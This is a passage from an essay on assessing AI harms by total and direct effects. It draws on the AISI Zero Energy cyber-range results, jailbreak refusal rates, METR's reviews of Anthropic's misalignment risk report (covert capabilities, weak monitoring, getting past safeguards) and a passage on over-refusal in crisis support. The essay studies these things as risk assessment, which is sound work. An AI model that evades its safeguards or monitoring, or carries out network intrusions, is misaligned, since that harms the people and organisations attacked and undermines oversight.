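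Richens and colleagues make a different argument, about AI systems. They prove that, under mild conditions, a system whose objective depends only on actual outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if its developers retrain it in the new environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an overall expected benefit to the user and a lower expected harm. This result should trouble anyone who prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2, but it won't persuade Dawid and Senn, who don't accept that this kind of harm should guide decisions.

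A penalty for causing harm is also hard to apply in practice. The chatbot lowers the risk of serious harm by 0.2 points, so its score with the penalty is 0.2 − λ × the percentage of people it harms. That percentage could be anything from 0 to 3.4, so if λ is more than about 0.06, the trial data can't determine whether the score is positive. Even a slight extra weight on causing harm therefore leaves the decision unresolved. Koch and colleagues note that trial data can determine the expected score only for a limited class of preferences, which doesn't include this one.

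The two sides disagree less often than it may seem. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, describes the rule that gives harm extra weight as a generalisation of the usual rule based on averages. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

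Both views also give a health service a reason to find out who is at risk. In the example with two age groups, the chatbot raises the risk for users under 50 and lowers it for older users. Offering it only to the older half would reduce the overall risk to 3.0%, compared with 3.4% if everyone has it and 3.6% if nobody does. This is the best option under Dawid and Senn's rule because the fewest people come to harm, and someone who gives extra weight to causing harm can support it because it spares the younger users.

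## Reporting both effects in safety evaluations

Before a health service can limit the chatbot to older users, somebody has to publish separate figures for the two age groups and an overall result to compare them with. Developers of frontier models rarely publish results this complete. Most of their evaluations are component tests of what a model can do, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it behaves as its developers intend.

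### What developers report now

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra illustrate the usual practice. *Path to Astra* reports that, in a test using requests designed to get past its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks in a new set of alignment tests.

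The refusal rate doesn't show how many attacks the safeguards prevent, because an attacker can try more than once. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

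Refusals can also do harm. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people in a crisis without support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends measuring whether a model's responses raise or lower the likelihood of harm, and counting refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. These measures come closer to capturing the total effect. But graders still have to guess what users will do with the responses, and Bean and colleagues' medical trial showed how poorly a model's answers can predict its users' decisions.

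Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to reporting both kinds of effect. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, includes separate claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harmful things unnoticed), that known misalignment has a low expected harm, and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. The report then assesses particular pathways to harm and judges the overall risk. It also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier company, which is listed in the table of contents of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

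### A test with the defenders absent

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and that AISI had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

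With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 74%. Even a 74% rate would be a very large change from a model that never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

In mediation analysis terms, the result is close to a controlled direct effect. In every run, AISI turned off the models' safeguards and no security team watched the network, although automated protection on the network's computers stayed on. Similarly, a researcher might fix doctor visits at zero for every user of the medical chatbot.

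The correspondence isn't exact. A security team's response is a mediator, but safeguards are part of the product, so turning them off changes the system under test. AISI also had no comparison group of human attackers working without AI, and it measured control of a simulated network rather than actual harm.

The result may not hold when defenders are present. A model that always succeeds on an unwatched network might usually fail against an alert security team, or it might finish before the team notices. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give defenders some time to react, but its fastest took just over five.

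Other features of the test could have made the models look more or less capable than they are. A setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most companies use. But AISI describes the results as a minimum and notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

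Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices the centre commonly sees. He was judging the effect with defences at their present level. Expected harm also depends on who would attack, whether they could get past the safeguards, and how much the same models help defenders.

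The result is still the right one for deciding how much protection a model needs, because it shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. It may soon describe a common situation, since Haigh expects open models, whose safeguards users can often remove, to reach comparable abilities during 2027. Haigh bases this on AISI's finding that open models lag the best models by four to six months.

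Zero Energy also covers more of the chain of events leading to harm than most cyber tests do. AISI explains in its Frontier AI Trends Report that even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. For this reason, it had earlier built a simulated network with a 32-step attack, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. But even a complete attack on a simulated company is only one link in the chain from a model's release to people's losses.

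### Why the reason for a low risk matters

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

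The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

An invented example shows why the reason for a low risk matters. In it, a model causes a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one, attempts to, and gets past the safeguards. Each probability below assumes that the previous condition holds.

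| | Capable | Makes the attempt | Gets past the safeguards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Model B | 100% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Model A's successor | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Models A and B have the same total risk, so an assessor who sees only that number will treat them alike. But A is safe mainly because it is incapable. If its developer makes the next version more capable and changes nothing else, the risk rises a hundredfold. Model B's low risk is more durable, but a more capable successor might also be better at evading its safeguards.

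Limited capability has supported several of METR's favourable verdicts. It was an important reason for the verdict in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence showed that the model wasn't capable enough, rather than because of the evidence in Anthropic's report.

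This support may now be weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review concerns automated research rather than misalignment, but a model that can do more AI research could probably also do more damage if it is misaligned.

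### Chaining the steps to harm

To combine evidence about capability, safeguards and attackers, analysts can build a quantitative risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that they developed mainly for cyberattacks. They start with a scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They then estimate four factors:

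- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each one makes in a year
- the chance of success at each necessary step
- the damage from a successful attack

They estimate each factor first without AI, using past incidents where they can, and then with AI. Since there is little direct evidence for the second estimate, they ask experts to connect it to a benchmark. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group is to succeed at this step with help from a model that can solve a particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts each give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times and calculates the harm for each draw, which gives a range for the total harm.

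Here is a small chain with invented numbers. The defenders do better in the second column because they use AI too.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching valuable systems, once inside | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that defenders fail to stop the attack in time | 50% | 40% |
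| Successful attacks each year | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Damage, at $1 million per successful attack | $7.5 million | $57.6 million |

AI raises the damage from $7.5 million to $57.6 million a year, so its total effect is $50.1 million of extra damage a year. To separate the effect of the attackers' use of AI from that of the defenders', we can keep the defenders' failure rate at its old level of 50%. The damage with AI would then be $72 million, so the attackers' use of AI adds $64.5 million and the defenders' use removes $14.4 million.

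A test without defenders corresponds to a failure rate of 100% in both columns. The damage would then be $15 million without AI and $144 million with it, an increase of $129 million. This controlled direct effect is more than twice the total effect calculated from the same table.

A test on a simulated network might measure only the fourth row, where AI doubles the chance of reaching valuable systems. That change alone would double the damage, from $7.5 million to $15 million. In the full chain, damage rises to almost eight times its original level because AI also brings more attackers, more attempts and easier entry. A good cyber test can therefore understate the total effect as well as overstate it.

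Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly ignores the dependence between the number of attackers and their chance of success, though easier attacks would probably attract more people. In the chain above, 1,200 attempts with a 4.8% chance of success give 57.6 successful attacks. Suppose instead that the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 7.6%, and that criminals would make 600 attempts in the first case and 1,800 in the second. The averages are still 4.8% and 1,200, but the expected number of successful attacks is (12 + 136.8) ÷ 2 = 74.4, which is 29% higher.

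The method probably also underestimates the risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such cases separately. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that develop gradually, such as labour market disruption. A loss of skill among doctors may be just as hard to fit into a chain of separate steps.

The accuracy of the experts' numbers is uncertain. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues gave him 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he disputed all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could recognise bad estimates of the world without AI, but it doesn't show whether experts can predict what attackers will do with a future model.

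### Arguing from differences

Developers also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence in them. In a comparative safety case, the developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one that people have already accepted. The developer then has to examine only the differences between the two models and doesn't need to estimate the whole risk.

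The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a version of this argument for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score higher on relevant capability benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would raise the risk.

The logic is sound if the list of differences is complete, because the damage can't rise if no row in the invented chain gets worse. But some rows depend on things that model tests don't cover. A new model with the same capabilities and safeguards at half the price might lead criminals to make twice as many attempts, and the damage would then double even though every test result stayed the same. Comparing each model with the previous one can also let small increases accumulate, as in the example of the 5% limit on each release.

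The argument is inconclusive when one factor gets worse and another improves. GPT-6 Astra refuses more forbidden requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share that gets through on OpenAI's test fell by a factor of almost five. But GPT-6 Astra also succeeds in attacks that the older model never completed. Whether the better refusals offset this new capability depends on the rest of the chain, so the developer still has to estimate the total effect.

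### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, with no deduction for benefits. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. These risks can include harm that occurs through users' reactions. Article 9 also requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, so a system with a low overall risk can still fail this requirement because of a single hazard.

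Under Article 27, public bodies and some private companies must assess how their use of a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights. They have to state the period of use, the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups face. They do not have to estimate what would happen to the same groups without the system.

The Act does require public authorities to consider benefits in some decisions. The European Commission must do so when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Where police are allowed to use live facial recognition in public places, they must consider the harm that would occur without it and the consequences of its use for people's rights. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that explicitly require a comparison with what would happen without the system.

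Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society that can spread at scale. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. As Murray and colleagues note, it names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. They must model how each risk could lead to harm and decide, with a safety margin, whether it is acceptable. The procedure covers indirect effects within the scenarios they model, but it has no general step for subtracting a model's benefits.

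The Digital Services Act requires providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, including risks from their algorithms and from how people use the service. These include harm to public health, elections and people's mental wellbeing, so the assessment covers indirect effects and spillovers. Providers can't offset a harm to one group with a benefit to another, but when they choose countermeasures they must consider the effects on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

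ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. Unlike the two laws, it recommends documenting foreseeable benefits alongside foreseeable harms, but it doesn't provide a formula for combining them.

| Rule | Does it reach indirect effects? | Can benefits offset harms? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if they are foreseeable and affect health, safety or rights | Not in general |
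| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes, within the systemic risks assessed | It has no general deduction for benefits |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, including effects of how people use a service | No, but countermeasures must take account of rights |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | The organisation records both and does its own weighing |

A company could follow all four without publishing a total effect, because none of them generally requires it to estimate the difference from a stated baseline.

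Product rules can be more explicit about benefits. If a company intends its chatbot to diagnose illness, the chatbot may count as a medical device in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation then requires any risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. The company can therefore weigh the benefit of good advice against the harm of missed appointments. It isn't clear that benefits to the company or to other patients count in the same way.

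### The case for reporting both

The total effect can hide a harm that a developer could remove. A developer who sees only the chatbot's total of −0.2 percentage points has little reason to redesign it to restore doctor visits. If a health service sees only the −1.4 points from the advice, it will expect seven times the improvement that its patients get.

Reporting both effects also helps readers update an assessment when conditions change. If defenders in the cyberattack example halved their failure rate with AI from 40% to 20%, anyone with the whole chain could work out that the damage would fall from $57.6 million to $28.8 million, while someone who knew only the total would have to start again. METR's judgement about Anthropic is similarly useful because readers can see from it which future change would undermine the low estimate.

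Comparing the two effects can also reveal problems that neither would reveal alone. If a developer reports a large benefit from its safeguards but harm in real use stays the same, either the safeguards don't work as well as they appeared to in tests or another route has become more harmful.

### Objections and replies

Critics can reply that the split often rests on untestable assumptions. Without the cross-world assumption, for example, the chatbot's direct effect could be anywhere from −3.6 to +1.4 points, even after a second trial that randomises visits. If an assessor prints −1.4 next to the result of a randomised trial, readers may trust both equally.

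This justifies leaving out some splits, but not reporting only a total. Researchers can often measure a controlled direct effect by fixing a condition themselves, as AISI did when it tested models without defenders. They can also test two versions of a product, such as a chatbot with and without reminders to see a doctor. When the data support neither approach, the assessor can report a range or say that the routes could not be separated.

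Another objection is that reporting two numbers lets people choose the one they like. In the cyberattack example, an AI company could advertise that its products save defenders $14.4 million a year, while its critics warn of $129 million in extra damage on undefended networks. Both figures are correct. Qualifications also get lost when other people repeat a result. News reports already differ on Zero Energy. Help Net Security describes it as hardened, while Mathur calls it "weakly defended", though with stronger controls. "Weakly defended" probably applies to AISI's earlier simulation.

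A developer who publishes only one effect can choose the more favorable one before publication, when nobody else can see the other. Naming the main result in advance is a better protection against this, and for a deployment decision that result should be the total effect. The assessor can then report the effect through each route to explain the total, and show how these effects add up to it, including any interaction. Someone can still quote one part misleadingly, but readers will have the figures they need to object.

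The hardest objection to reporting both effects is that no trial can measure either one for rare catastrophes such as a biological attack. Both numbers then depend on experts' estimates for each step, and if those estimates are poor, both numbers are unreliable. The work also takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues found that a single cyber model could take up to a month of part-time work by experts with a rare combination of skills.

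Murray and colleagues reply that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significant". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and actual damage doesn't rise, analysts know they have to revise the model. This works for cybercrime, where there are many incidents each year. It works much less well for events that have never happened, because both a low and a moderately high estimate would predict another year without a catastrophe.

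For such risks, an assessor should report measurements separately from estimates. The measurements are results such as AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs. For the total effect, the assessor should give a range based on expert judgement and identify the least certain steps, or say that nobody can estimate it. Leaving out the total effect is worse, because readers will then supply their own estimate and may mistake the capability result for the expected harm.

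The case for reporting both effects is strong, but it is stronger for the total effect. Every assessment that informs a deployment decision should address the total effect, even if only to say that it is unknown. The assessment should also report effects by route when researchers have measured them, or when a decision depends on them and the assessor can defend the assumptions. A speculative split adds little and may leave the reader worse off.

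### A reporting template

The template below puts these recommendations into eight entries. The example uses the medical chatbot and the invented figures from earlier, and assumes a trial with about 133,000 people in each group.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The world used for comparison | Whatever patients would otherwise use, including search engines and other chatbots |
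| Population | Who took part, and whom the result is meant to cover | Adult patients of one health service, whether or not they opened the chatbot |
| Period | How long the assessor followed them, and which version they used | One year, with one fixed version |
| Total effect | The difference by every route, with its uncertainty | Serious harm in 3.4% of people with access and 3.6% without it, a difference of −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.06) |
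| Routes examined | The named mediators and the effect through each | Advice, with doctor visits as they would have been without the chatbot: −1.4 points. Fewer visits, among people who have the advice: +1.2 points |
| Assumptions | What each figure depends on | Total: random access, and no effect of one patient's access on another. Routes: also no unrecorded common causes of visits and illness, and cross-world independence |
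| Who is harmed | Groups that do worse, and limits on the fraction harmed | Risk rose from 1.2% to 2.0% under the age of 50 and fell from 6.0% to 4.8% among older people. The chatbot harmed between 0.4% and 3.4% of all patients |
| What was not measured | Known gaps that could change the decision | Waiting times for other patients, doctors' loss of skill, harm after the first year, and the effect of later versions |

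For Zero Energy, the baseline would be GPT-5.6 Sol, the population would be a single simulated network, and the route examined would be an unaided attack with the safeguards off and no security team. The total effect would be listed as "not estimated", and the unmeasured items would include help to human attackers, the response of a security team, and any benefit to defenders.
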